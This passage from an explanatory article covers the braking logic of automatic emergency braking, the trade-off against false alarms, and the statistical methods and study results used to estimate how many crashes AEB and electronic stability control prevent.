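Since *d* equals *v* times the TTC, the required deceleration equals *v*/(2 × TTC). With a TTC of 1 second, a car at 50 km/h has to brake at 6.9 m/s², which it can do on a dry road. A car at 100 km/h would have to brake at 13.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary cars can manage. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, the formula uses the closing speed instead of *v*.

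The simple version of TTC also fails when the vehicle ahead is braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the one in front starts to brake at 5 m/s². At that instant the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. One second later the gap is 17.5 metres and closing at 5 m/s, which gives a TTC of 3.5 seconds. But if the front car keeps braking and the one behind doesn't, they will collide in 1.8 seconds. Designers may assume either constant speed or constant acceleration when they calculate TTC, according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021). Assuming constant acceleration accounts for the front car's braking.

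In published designs, explicit rules usually take over from machine learning at this point. Pan and colleagues say that production systems mainly work from a list of tracked objects, and a rule then decides from their positions and speeds whether to brake. The AEB that Zimmermann and colleagues simulated brakes only when all of the following are true:

- The sensors have detected the other vehicle, and the predicted paths lead to a frontal collision.
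- The TTC is below 1.25 seconds.
- The distance left is no more than the car needs to stop.
- The driver can no longer steer clear within a set limit of sideways acceleration.
- The car is not accelerating at more than 1 m/s².

An engineer can check a rule like this line by line and calculate what it will do in any situation, which is much harder with a neural network. Pan and colleagues warn that networks can produce detections that are hard to explain and can perform worse in rare traffic situations that their training data hardly covered. An explicit braking rule does not remove this problem, because it will still act on a wrong list of objects.

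### How much braking the last second can do

Zimmermann and colleagues set full braking at a deceleration of 9 m/s², close to the limit for a good dry road. At that rate and with no delay, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 43 metres from 100 km/h.

Real brakes take time to respond. In the Bosch model, nothing happens for the first 0.12 seconds after the command, and the deceleration then builds up over another 0.2 seconds. This adds about 3 metres at 50 km/h and 6 metres at 100 km/h:

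| Speed | Distance to stop, no delay | TTC at which braking must start | Distance to stop, with delay | TTC at which the command must come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 0.8 s | 14 m | 1.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s | 49 m | 1.8 s |

Now suppose the car is doing 100 km/h and braking starts when the TTC is 1.0 second, which is 27.8 metres from the obstacle. With no delay, the speed at impact follows from

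*v*(impact)² = *v*² − 2*ad* = 27.8² − 2 × 9 × 27.8 ≈ 272

This gives 16.5 m/s, or about 59 km/h. The car still crashes, but it has lost 65 percent of its kinetic energy, which depends on the square of speed. With the brake delay included, the car hits at about 70 km/h and has lost only half of its energy. At 50 km/h, the same command at 1.0 second stops the car with a few centimetres to spare.

A limit on TTC therefore also limits the speed from which a car can stop in time. With the same delay, a system that is allowed to brake only once TTC falls to 1.25 seconds can avoid hitting a stationary obstacle from at most about 67 km/h. Above that speed, it can only make the crash less severe.

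These figures assume a dry road. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, as on a very wet road, the car can decelerate at only about 3.9 m/s². At 50 km/h, a system that assumed 9 m/s² would wait until the car was 11 metres from the obstacle before braking, and the car would hit it at about 38 km/h. Zimmermann and colleagues list unknown low friction as a separate reason for AEB to fail. One remedy, which *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* credits to Jeon and colleagues, is to raise the TTC threshold as friction falls. The car would first have to estimate the friction, which is as hard for AEB as for stability control. IIHS (2022) reported that in real traffic AEB brings smaller benefits on wet or snowy roads and where the speed limit is 70 mph (113 km/h) or more, as these calculations would suggest.

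### From warning to standstill

Most systems act in stages, with the mildest action first. Volvo Cars' *Subfunctions for City Safety* describes three: a warning, then help for a driver who is braking too gently, then automatic braking.

The warning combines a light, a sound and, at higher speeds, a short pulse of the brakes that the driver can feel. Under the UN rules, when a car is closing on another too fast for AEB to avoid the collision, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can predict the collision that early. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites about 0.7 seconds as the time a driver takes to recognise the need to brake and respond, so a driver who gets only the minimum warning would start braking at about the same time as the car.

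Many systems also pre-fill the brakes around this time. The pump pushes a little fluid towards the wheels, moving the pads up to the discs without noticeably slowing the car. If full braking follows, it takes effect sooner.

Partial braking often comes next. The prototypes in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) began braking at 4 m/s² when the TTC was between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, and increased to 9 m/s² if the danger grew. Partial braking also alerts the driver and gains time. In the example at 100 km/h, adding 0.6 seconds of braking at 4 m/s² before the point where full braking starts would reduce the impact speed from 59 to about 43 km/h.

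A car can also brake partially on weaker evidence, because a mistake does less harm. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that full automatic braking must meet strict functional safety requirements, while braking at up to 4 m/s² is considered exempt. They therefore allowed radio messages from other vehicles to trigger partial braking, but required the car's own sensors to confirm the danger before it braked fully.

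If the driver is already braking, the system compares the driver's braking with the deceleration needed to avoid the obstacle. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² but the car needs 7, the system adds the missing 3. The stated purpose of the American standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers don't brake or don't brake hard enough. Some of its tests include pressing the brake pedal about a second after the warning.

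Automatic braking is the last step, and the system applies either full force or only as much as the situation requires. It also cuts engine power, as stability control does, because a distracted driver's foot may still be on the accelerator, making the engine work against the brakes. If the obstacle is a slower vehicle, Volvo's system slows the car to match its speed. If the obstacle is stationary and the car stops in time, the system holds the car there until the driver acts.

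The driver can override the braking at any point. In a Volvo, this takes a firm push on the accelerator. The UN rules accept any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator right down or using the indicator. Just resting a foot on the pedal should not count. But the system has to infer intention from pedal movement, so it can mistake a driver who panics and presses the wrong pedal for one who is deliberately accelerating out of danger.

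### Braking early or braking for nothing

Volvo Cars says it designed City Safety to activate as late as possible, to avoid unnecessary intervention. Most situations that look like the start of a crash don't end in one, because the driver brakes or steers in time.

In one ordinary situation that the UN rules use to assess false reactions, a car approaches a tight bend while a pedestrian stands behind the barrier on the outside, directly in line with the lane. The car begins to turn at about 22 km/h, with a TTC to the pedestrian of no more than 1.6 seconds, but nobody is in danger. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a straight road, with the same TTC to a stopped lorry, must brake almost immediately to avoid a crash. A system that braked whenever the TTC fell below 1.6 seconds would correctly brake for the lorry but would also brake unnecessarily for the pedestrian.

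Required deceleration distinguishes these two cases, since the first car would need to brake at only 1.9 m/s² and can wait. But it can't show whether a driver at 100 km/h hasn't noticed the lorry or is about to change lanes, because the sensor readings may be identical until the driver acts.

*Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of deciding when to act. The system can act when the time to collision falls below a fixed threshold, just before a crash becomes unavoidable, or when the driver could no longer avoid the crash comfortably. The third rule makes the system act earlier than the second, because drivers normally brake and steer well within the car's physical limits. A driver who can no longer avoid the crash comfortably has probably not seen the danger, although some people normally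 drive that way.

A system can reduce false braking further by waiting until steering can no longer avoid the crash either. But at higher speeds, a driver can still swerve around an obstacle after it is too late to stop, so a system that waits until neither option would work brakes too late to prevent the crash. Zimmermann and colleagues list this wait as one reason automatic braking can fail.

The golf cart of Akula and colleagues is set at the other extreme. It braked in all 33 staged runs with a real threat, and also in all 3 runs in which the objects were near the cart but outside its path. Their test of the camera check on 317 labelled image areas shows what a stricter setting would cost:

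| Share of edge pixels required | Real obstacles missed | Areas without an obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1 of 159 | 80 of 158 |
| 8 percent | 29 of 159 | 24 of 158 |

Akula and colleagues expect the stricter setting to reduce false braking substantially, but it may not have helped in those three runs, because objects beside the road have edges too. Their published braking rule has conditions for distance, TTC and edges, but doesn't require the object to be in the cart's path. It also allows braking at a TTC of up to 3.5 seconds, which at 30 km/h means a stationary object up to 29 metres away. The system only considers objects within 25 metres, so at that speed the TTC condition doesn't rule out any stationary object.

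Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem because real emergencies are so rare. A driver passes many thousands of parked cars, signs and bridges for every collision. If a system wrongly braked for only one in a thousand of them, nearly all of its braking would be false. Hard braking for no reason can cause a crash with the car behind, and the UN rules warn that too many false reactions may lead drivers to switch the system off. Production vehicles still sometimes brake unnecessarily. Opel tells owners of its Vivaro van that the system may do so in parking garages, for traffic signs in a curve or for vehicles in another lane, and that this is normal.

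Engineers can ease the trade-off by reducing delay. If the combined response of the sensors and brakes is 0.2 seconds faster, the system can wait 0.2 seconds longer before it triggers the brakes and still stop the car in the same place. In that time, an attentive driver may begin to brake or steer, in which case the system no longer needs to act.

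## How can anyone count crashes that did not happen?

A crash that automatic braking prevents usually leaves no record, because the driver has nothing to report to the police or an insurer. Researchers therefore estimate how many crashes the equipped cars would have had without the system, usually from the records of similar cars that lack it. The system's effectiveness is the percentage by which the actual number of crashes falls below that estimate.

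Researchers can also use simulation. In *Evaluation of AEB Effectiveness Using Counterfactual Simulations of SHRP2 Naturalistic Crashes*, Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues took crashes recorded during a study of everyday driving and simulated what would have happened with AEB. The result depends on how closely the simulated system resembles those on sale. Most published figures come from comparing real cars.

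### Crashes per vehicle year

The most direct method divides the number of crashes by the time the cars were in use. In *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, Cicchino (2018) of IIHS studied models on which front crash prevention was optional. General Motors identified the cars that had it, and Cicchino matched them to police reports from 23 states and to HLDI's insurance records, which cover about 85 percent of insured American passenger vehicles.

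Cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into a vehicle ahead 236 times in 82,004 insured vehicle years, or 2.88 times per 1,000. Cars with neither did so 5.93 times per 1,000. The first rate is 51 percent lower, but some of that difference may come from who bought the cars and where they drove them.

Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events over time, can separate these influences. It treats the logarithm of the expected number of crashes as a sum:

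log(crashes) = log(vehicle years) + *b*₀ + *b*₁ × equipped + other terms

Here "equipped" is 1 for a car with the system and 0 for a car without it. With everything else equal, the crash rate of equipped cars divided by that of unequipped cars is *e* to the power *b*₁. Cicchino's *b*₁ was −0.57, which gives a ratio of 0.57, or a 43 percent reduction.

The other terms included the car's exact model and year, its headlights, the state, and the age, sex, marital status and risk level of the driver on the insurance policy. Some of these mattered more than the system did. Drivers aged 70 or over ran into the vehicle ahead 67 percent less often than drivers under 25.

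### Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

A vehicle year is a crude measure, because one car may cover five times the distance of another in the same year. Quasi-induced exposure gets around this with a control crash, a type that the system should not affect but that becomes more common the more a car is in traffic. For AEB, the usual choice is a crash in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, since that depends mainly on the other driver. The formula is

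effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

where S is the number of system-relevant crashes, C is the number of control crashes, and 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. Suppose the police reports for one model contain these crashes:

| | Striking (S) | Struck from behind (C) | S/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Without AEB | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The effectiveness is 1 − 0.5/1.0, or 50 percent. If the cars with AEB had covered twice the distance, they would have had about 1,000 striking and 2,000 struck crashes, and the result would be the same. The researcher doesn't need to know the mileage, or even how many of the cars are on the road.

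PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses this method on police reports from 16 states. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, it classifies a car as striking if the impact was at 11, 12 or 1 o'clock (the front), and as struck if it was at 5, 6 or 7 o'clock (the rear). It excludes cars that were parked or reversing.

PARTS calculates the ratio by logistic regression, which works like the Poisson version but predicts whether a crash was a striking or a control crash. Police reports describe the person who was driving, the weather, the light and the road, so the regression can adjust for them. An insurance policy lists only the driver the insurer used to set the price.

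Evaluating stability control requires a broader set of control crashes. According to Webb, earlier NHTSA evaluations used crashes in which the car was parked, was moving at under 10 mph (16 km/h), was hit from behind, or was not at fault in a multi-vehicle crash on a dry road.

### Does AEB affect the control crash?

The method gives a wrong answer if AEB changes how often other vehicles run into the back of the car. It might, because a car that brakes hard and late gives the driver behind little time to react. Suppose AEB really does halve striking crashes but also makes a car 10 percent more likely to be struck from behind. The equipped cars in the example would then have 1,100 control crashes:

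1 − (500/1,100) / (1,000/1,000) ≈ 0.55

The true 50 percent would appear as about 55 percent, and the harm AEB did by causing extra crashes would make it look better.

The evidence conflicts on whether cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) are hit from behind more often. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, found that cars with both forward collision warning and AEB were hit from behind 20 percent more often per insured vehicle year. In a study that used these crashes as its baseline, an increase of that size would make a true 50 percent reduction in crashes into the car ahead look like 58 percent. However, cars with only a warning, or with AEB that worked only at low speed, were hit from behind 12 to 13 percent less often.

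PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested how well control crashes stand in for distance driven. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, collected at dealers' workshops or sent by the vehicles. Per mile, vehicles with AEB had 6 percent fewer crashes in which they were struck from behind. A difference of that size would make quasi-induced exposure show a true 50 percent reduction as 47 percent. Using mileage, PARTS estimated that AEB reduced crashes in which the vehicle struck the one in front by 50 percent. Using control crashes, the estimate was 48 percent.

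The mileage study is probably the better guide to recent cars. It covers model years 2018 to 2023, while the crashes in Cicchino's study date from 2010 to 2014, when AEB was mostly an option on expensive cars. But the mileage study includes only one small SUV and one pickup from each carmaker, and it could not adjust for the driver's age, because odometers don't record who is driving.

Cicchino (2023), in *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, also analyzed the same pickups using both quasi-induced exposure and rates per registered vehicle year. The two methods gave similar results except for the effect of warnings alone on rear-end striking crashes of all severities.

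### Odds and risks

The formula compares two odds, each S divided by C. A risk would be S divided by all the crashes counted, S + C. In the worked example, the risks are 500/1,500 and 1,000/2,000, or 33 and 50 percent. Their ratio is 0.67, which would suggest that AEB prevents only a third of striking crashes. The odds ratio gives the right answer because control crashes stand in for distance driven. Total crashes can't, because they fall when AEB works.

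The odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost the same when the relevant crash is rare. Rollovers made up less than 1 percent of the crashes in Webb's evaluation of ESC, and she got an odds ratio of 0.516 and a risk ratio of 0.523, or reductions of 48.4 and 47.7 percent. (Her text gives the first reduction as "51.6 percent", which is the odds ratio before it is subtracted from 1.) She compared rollovers with all other police-reported crashes, including some that ESC also prevents, so her estimate of the reduction is probably a little low.

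### How much could be chance?

Researchers usually give a 95 percent confidence interval with each estimate. If they could repeat a study many times with new crash data, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that chance was the only source of error.

For the logarithm of an odds ratio, the standard error is

√(1/S₁ + 1/C₁ + 1/S₀ + 1/C₀)

In the worked example this is 0.071, and the interval for effectiveness runs from 43 to 56 percent. With a tenth as many crashes in every cell, it would run from 22 to 68 percent. The smallest count has the most effect on the interval's width, which is why estimates for deaths are much less precise than estimates for minor damage. The intervals are lopsided in percentages because they are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect, though they may be equally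 compatible with a large one.

A confidence interval does not account for bias. PARTS covers so many crashes that its interval for AEB's effect on rear-end crashes of all severities is only 1.2 percentage points wide. A 10 percent change in the control crashes would shift the estimate by about four times that width.

### Counting insurance claims

HLDI calculates claim frequency, the number of claims per insured vehicle year, separately for each type of cover. In American insurance, collision cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own car. Property damage liability pays for damage the driver causes to other people's cars and property, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries the driver causes to others. AEB should affect the two liability covers most clearly, because a driver who runs into the car ahead is usually at fault.

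Insurance claims include many minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. If AEB reduces an impact from 30 km/h to 8 km/h, the drivers may swap details and leave without calling the police. The crash would then be missing from police data, just as if AEB had prevented it, but an insurer may still have to pay for a bumper.

However, claims often include little detail about how the crash happened, so rear-end crashes are mixed with scrapes in car parks and collisions at junctions. If a third of property damage claims came from running into the car ahead, and AEB halved those, total claim frequency would fall by only 17 percent. AEB can therefore have a large effect on rear-end crashes but a small effect on total claims. PARTS cites HLDI research in which driver assistance features reduced the frequency of bodily injury liability claims by up to 24 percent.

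### Different buyers, other equipment and systems switched off

People who pay extra for a safety system may be more careful drivers, or they may buy it because they know they are less careful. Adjusting for driver and vehicle characteristics reduced the difference in Cicchino's General Motors study from 51 to 43 percent. She warned that the buyers could still differ in ways the data didn't capture, which could bias the result in either direction.

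Quasi-induced exposure accounts for how much people drive but not how they drive. A driver who always keeps a long gap will strike the car ahead less often but may be struck just as often. Age has a similar effect. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), drivers aged 14 to 24 made up 24.3 percent of striking drivers but 11.7 percent of struck ones. If cars with AEB had fewer young drivers, they would have a lower ratio of striking to struck crashes even if AEB did nothing. A regression can adjust for age, but police reports don't record how closely someone usually follows.

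Researchers can reduce self-selection by leaving out cars whose buyers chose the system separately. Cicchino and Kidd (2023), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, used only versions of each model on which FCW and AEB were either standard or unavailable. Some self-selection remains, because a buyer could still choose a more expensive version. In his ESC study, Webb compared models from before and after the manufacturer made ESC standard, which leaves less room for self-selection.

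A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because a manufacturer may improve several things at once. Webb therefore started from a list of 136 models that had gained ESC without any other safety or body changes at the same time. AEB is harder to isolate, and published estimates of its effect usually include the effects of other systems. All the cars with AEB in the PARTS data also had FCW, and the General Motors cars with AEB had adaptive cruise control too.

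Carmakers' records show whether the factory fitted a system, but not whether it was switched on or working when the car crashed. If AEB prevents half of striking crashes when it is on, and a tenth of otherwise similar drivers have switched it off, the measured effectiveness will be 45 percent. That is a fair estimate of what fitting AEB achieves in practice, but it understates the benefit to a driver who leaves it on.

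### When every new car has the system

All these designs need cars without the system for comparison, and few new cars now lack it. HLDI estimated that front crash prevention was standard on 73 percent of model series for 2022, according to Cicchino and Kidd. In the PARTS data, about half of the crashed cars from model year 2019 still lacked AEB, but later model years include too few cars without it for a reliable comparison.

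Comparing a 2022 car with AEB to a 2019 car without it would exaggerate the benefit, because newer cars tend to have fewer crashes anyway. PARTS corrects for this from model year 2020 onwards:

1. It takes only the cars without AEB from 2015 to 2019 and estimates how much the logarithm of the odds of a striking crash changes with each model year.
2. It compares the equipped cars of each later year with the unequipped cars of 2019.
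3. It subtracts the yearly change, multiplied by the number of years since 2019.

Suppose that the odds fell by 3 percent with each model year among cars without AEB, and that the odds for 2022 cars with AEB are 55 percent lower than for 2019 cars without it. Over three years, the trend alone would multiply the odds by 0.97³, or about 0.91. Dividing the observed ratio of 0.45 by 0.91 gives 0.49, so the corrected effectiveness is 51 percent instead of 55.

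The correction assumes that the trend continued at the same rate after 2019, and hardly any new cars without AEB are left to test that assumption. If the trend levelled off, PARTS is subtracting too much and understating AEB's effect, but if it steepened, PARTS is overstating the effect. Any error grows with each model year, so the estimates for the newest systems are the least certain.

### How police grade injuries

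American police grade injuries in their crash reports on the KABCO scale. K means a death, A a serious injury, B a minor to moderate injury, C a possible injury and O no injury. Researchers classify a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. Some grades are wrong because police officers, not doctors, assign them.

Studies define "injury crash" differently. Cicchino and Kidd include severity levels K, A, B and C, while the "moderate or worse" group in the PARTS study leaves out C, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

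When PARTS analyses injuries, it counts only striking crashes of the chosen injury grades but keeps control crashes of every grade, because they are used only to measure exposure. The injury count falls both when AEB prevents a crash and when it slows the car enough that everyone walks away unhurt, and the data can't separate these two effects.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to study in this way. Only 2.1 percent of the crashed vehicles in the PARTS data were in the fatal or serious group, and a separate model for deaths was unstable. PARTS also cites research suggesting that the assumptions behind quasi-induced exposure may not hold for fatal crashes. PARTS plans to use the national register of fatal crashes with a different measure of exposure.

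### Half of which crashes?

A 50 percent effectiveness for AEB applies only to crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead. Rear-end crashes made up about a third of all American police-reported crashes in 2016, according to Cicchino. Halving them would prevent about a sixth of all crashes, and only once every vehicle had the system. In a 2017 study, she estimated that FCW and AEB on all vehicles could have prevented almost 1 million police-reported crashes in 2014, about 16 percent of the 6.06 million that Webb lists for that year.

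The share is smaller still for an individual car, partly because each rear-end crash also involves a car that was hit from behind. The General Motors cars in Cicchino's study were in 40,800 crashes and ran into the vehicle ahead in 4,098 of them, or about 10 percent. Halving those would prevent about 5 percent of the cars' crashes.

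## How many crashes has stability control prevented?

ESC prevents about 38 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes in cars and 56 percent in light trucks, the American category for SUVs, pickups and vans. These estimates come from *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014), and NHTSA has since used them to calculate how many lives ESC saves. They exclude crashes in which the vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal. ESC prevents a much smaller share of all crashes, probably 5 to 10 percent, because drivers lose control in few of them.

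### The insurers' estimates

In a 2004 study that Dang summarises, Charles Farmer of IIHS compared crash rates per vehicle for otherwise identical models with and without ESC. In seven states over two years, the cars and SUVs with ESC had 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes (95 percent confidence interval 33 to 48). In three years of national data, they had 56 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes (39 to 68). The reduction in crashes of all kinds was only 7 percent (3 to 10).

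In 2006, Farmer had 50 percent more data than before, from ten states, and could analyze cars and SUVs separately. ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 33 percent in cars and 49 percent in SUVs. It reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 53 percent in cars and 59 percent in SUVs, a difference that could be due to chance.

Farmer's 2010 update covered fatal crashes from 1999 to 2008. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) systems can reduce the risk of fatal crashes* (2013) describes the method. Farmer studied models that went from no ESC to standard ESC without any other significant design change. He multiplied the crash rate of the version without ESC by the number of registered vehicles with it to estimate how many crashes there would have been if ESC had no effect. The actual number was 33 percent lower. Single-vehicle fatal crashes were 49 percent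 lower than expected, and multiple-vehicle fatal crashes were 20 percent lower.

The 33 percent was about 10 percentage points below his earlier estimate by the same method. Between the two estimates, ESC had spread from luxury and sports cars to ordinary ones. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) still gives a reduction of about half for fatal single-vehicle crashes and 20 percent for fatal multiple-vehicle crashes. For fatal single-vehicle rollovers, it gives reductions of 72 percent in cars and 75 percent in SUVs.

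### The regulator's estimates

NHTSA's analysts compared crashes that ESC might prevent with crashes it should not affect, so they did not need registration counts. In Dang's first results, from 2004, cars with ESC had 30 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes, and SUVs with ESC had 63 percent fewer. Her 2007 report used police records from seven states as well as the national register of fatal crashes, but most of the vehicles with ESC were still luxury models, and none were pickups or minivans. She found that in cars, systems that can brake all four wheels reduced run-off-road crashes significantly more than systems that can brake only two.

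In *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, Sivinski (2011) added more ordinary models and a nationally representative sample of police reports. Sivinski found that ESC reduced all police-reported crashes by 6 percent (2 to 10) and single-vehicle crashes by 50 percent (42 to 58).

The main estimates for fatal single-vehicle crashes, in percent, are:

| Study | Cars | SUVs or light trucks | Together |
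|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, 2004 | – | – | 56 (39–68) |
| Farmer, 2006 | 53 | 59 | 56 |
| Dang, 2007 | 36 | 63 | – |
| Farmer, 2010 | – | – | 49 |
| Sivinski, 2011 | 50 (32–63) | 55 (46–62) | 49 (42–56) |
| Kahane, 2014 | 38 (30–45) | 56 (50–61) | – |

Sivinski's detailed results give 50 percent for cars and 55 percent for light trucks, but his executive summary swaps the two figures. NHTSA later repeated the swapped figures when it described how its estimates had changed, which makes the fall in its estimate for cars look larger than it was.

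Kahane had much more data, covering 59 car models, 54 light-truck models and fatal crashes up to 2011. He compared up to three model years on either side of the change to ESC. Many light trucks gained rollover curtains, airbags that cover the side windows when the vehicle rolls, at about the same time as ESC, which could have inflated the rollover results. He therefore dropped 19 light-truck models that had received both at once from the rollover analysis.

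His "first-event rollovers" are single-vehicle crashes that begin with the vehicle rolling over, or with a kerb or ditch tripping it. Among the cars, these fell from 353 without ESC to 98 with it, while control crashes fell from 1,437 to 986. The odds ratio is (98/986)/(353/1,437), or 0.405, a reduction of 59.5 percent. The full results are:

| Fatal crashes | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| First-event rollovers | 59.5% (48.7–68.1) | 74.0% (67.7–79.1) |
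| Other single-vehicle crashes | 31.3% (22.1–39.4) | 45.5% (39.2–51.1) |
| Multiple-vehicle crashes, driver at fault | 16.1% (4.3–26.1) | 16.1% (7.8–23.7) |

The 31.3 percent figure for cars replaced an earlier NHTSA figure of 47 percent for crashes into fixed objects. Kahane called the earlier one "implausibly high" and attributed it to too little data.

Webb studied rollovers again in 2025, this time including crashes of every severity. She used data on 122 models from police-reported crashes between 2013 and 2015, the last years in which a suitable database still had enough older vehicles without ESC. She estimated that the risk of a single-vehicle first-event rollover was 47.7 percent lower with ESC.

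The interval around her estimate runs from 16 to 67 percent, so it is compatible with Kahane's result for cars and also with a much weaker effect. Webb adjusted for travel speed, so she had to leave out the 51 percent of vehicles for which police had not recorded a speed. She saw no sign of a pattern in the missing speeds. Before any adjustment, rollovers made up 1.21 percent of crashes without ESC and 0.51 percent with it, a drop of 58 percent. Adjusting for speed may understate ESC's benefit. If ESC mainly prevents fast crashes, the crashes that remain will be slower on average, and the adjustment then removes part of the benefit.

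### Why the two sets of figures differ

The methods give more similar results than the headline figures suggest. According to Sivinski, his study and Farmer's 2010 update covered almost the same vehicle models, and both found a 49 percent reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes.

Farmer found a 20 percent reduction in crashes with other vehicles, but Sivinski found 6 percent. Much of the difference comes from how NHTSA calculates its figure. Its control crashes include those in which the driver was not at fault, so it has to assume that ESC has no effect on them. Sivinski found a 16 percent reduction when the driver was at fault. That was true of 907 of the 2,384 vehicles without ESC in fatal multiple-vehicle crashes, so the reduction across all of them is 6 percent.

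A rate per registered vehicle does not depend on that assumption. It would reflect crashes avoided because a driver who was not at fault kept control while swerving around someone who was. It would also reflect anything else that made the newer version safer or changed how far people drove it, so 20 percent may be too high, just as 6 percent may be too low.

IIHS put the reduction in single-vehicle crashes for cars at about half, and NHTSA put it at 38 percent. The gap probably has more to do with which cars the analysts could study. Sivinski's estimate of 50 percent for cars was based on 378 fatal single-vehicle crashes, while Kahane had more than 2,300 and a wider range of models. A University of Michigan team cited by Dang had already found reductions of 31 percent for cars and 50 percent for SUVs, closer to Kahane's result than to Farmer's.

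### Why SUVs gain the most

SUVs are taller for their width than cars. Engineers measure this with the static stability factor, which is half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. A vehicle with a lower factor rolls more easily once a kerb or soft ground trips it. Sivinski gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.5 for passenger vehicles.

ESC reduces rollovers more than any other type of crash, and light trucks have more rollovers than cars. Among the vehicles without ESC in Sivinski's data, rollovers made up 44 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes for light trucks and 19 percent for cars. ESC would therefore prevent a larger share of these crashes for light trucks even if it reduced each type of crash by the same percentage in both kinds of vehicle.

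ESC also makes a vehicle's shape matter less to its rollover risk. In state crash data from 2004 to 2011, NHTSA found that raising the static stability factor by 0.01 cut a car's odds of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash by 4.7 percent without ESC, but only 2.0 percent with it.

Proportions can't fully explain why light trucks benefited more from ESC than cars, because Kahane found the same difference within each type of single-vehicle crash. Sivinski says that light trucks are more prone to losing control. In his study, newer light trucks also seemed to benefit less from ESC than older ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the newer trucks handled better even without ESC, it would have had fewer losses of control to prevent.

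### Why fatal crashes fall more than minor ones

ESC is irrelevant to most crashes. In Webb's data, 63 percent of the vehicles were parked, reversing, moving at under 10 mph (16 km/h) or hit from behind. Only about 11 percent were in single-vehicle crashes that did not involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Halving those single-vehicle crashes would reduce the total by 5 to 6 percent, close to what Sivinski measured.

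About half of the 28,000 fatal crashes that passenger vehicles had each year in the early 2000s involved a single vehicle, according to Insurance-Canada.ca. If stability control halved these single-vehicle crashes, the total would fall by about a quarter, even if it prevented no collisions between vehicles.

It is less clear whether ESC also prevents a larger share of fatal single-vehicle crashes than of minor ones. Farmer found in 2004 that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 56 percent and all single-vehicle crashes by 41 percent, and Dang's figures also showed a larger reduction in fatal crashes. But Sivinski found reductions of 49 percent for fatal crashes and 50 percent for all of them, and Webb found no significant difference in ESC's effect on fatal and nonfatal rollovers. Sivinski's explanation is that single-vehicle crashes mostly involve loss of control at high speed whether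 or not anyone dies.

### Results from other countries

Sweden's winters make it a good place to test ESC. A Swedish team including Claes Tingvall used rear-end crashes on dry roads as the comparison group, as Dang recounts. In 2006 the team reported that ESC had reduced serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes by 56 percent on wet roads and 49 percent on ice and snow. The margins of error, plus or minus 24 and 30 percentage points, were too wide to show whether ESC helps more on one surface than on the other.

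af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, collected results from twelve countries. The average reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes was 48 percent, but individual results ranged from 31 to 70. Some of the disagreement is hard to put down to roads or weather. For single-vehicle injury crashes in Finland, one team found a 14 percent reduction using control crashes, and another found 62 percent using crashes per kilometre without adjusting for differences between the groups. The years and definitions differed too. For fatal single-vehicle crashes in ordinary cars, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV gives a range of 30 to 50 percent, based on 15 international studies.

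### How many lives

NHTSA turns its percentages into lives with a short formula. If ESC prevents a share *E* of deaths, the *F* deaths that still occur in vehicles with ESC are only 1 − *E* of those that would have occurred without it. The number of lives saved is therefore

*F* × *E*/(1 − *E*)

In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of the relevant kind in cars with standard ESC. Using Kahane's value of 0.378 for *E* gives 857 lives saved in cars. For light trucks, 861 deaths and an *E* of 0.559 give 1,091 lives saved. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) reports a total of 1,949, which differs from the sum of these two figures by one because of rounding.

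The result is sensitive to *E*. Over Kahane's confidence intervals, the estimated number of lives saved ranges from 599 to 1,145 for cars and from 847 to 1,370 for light trucks.

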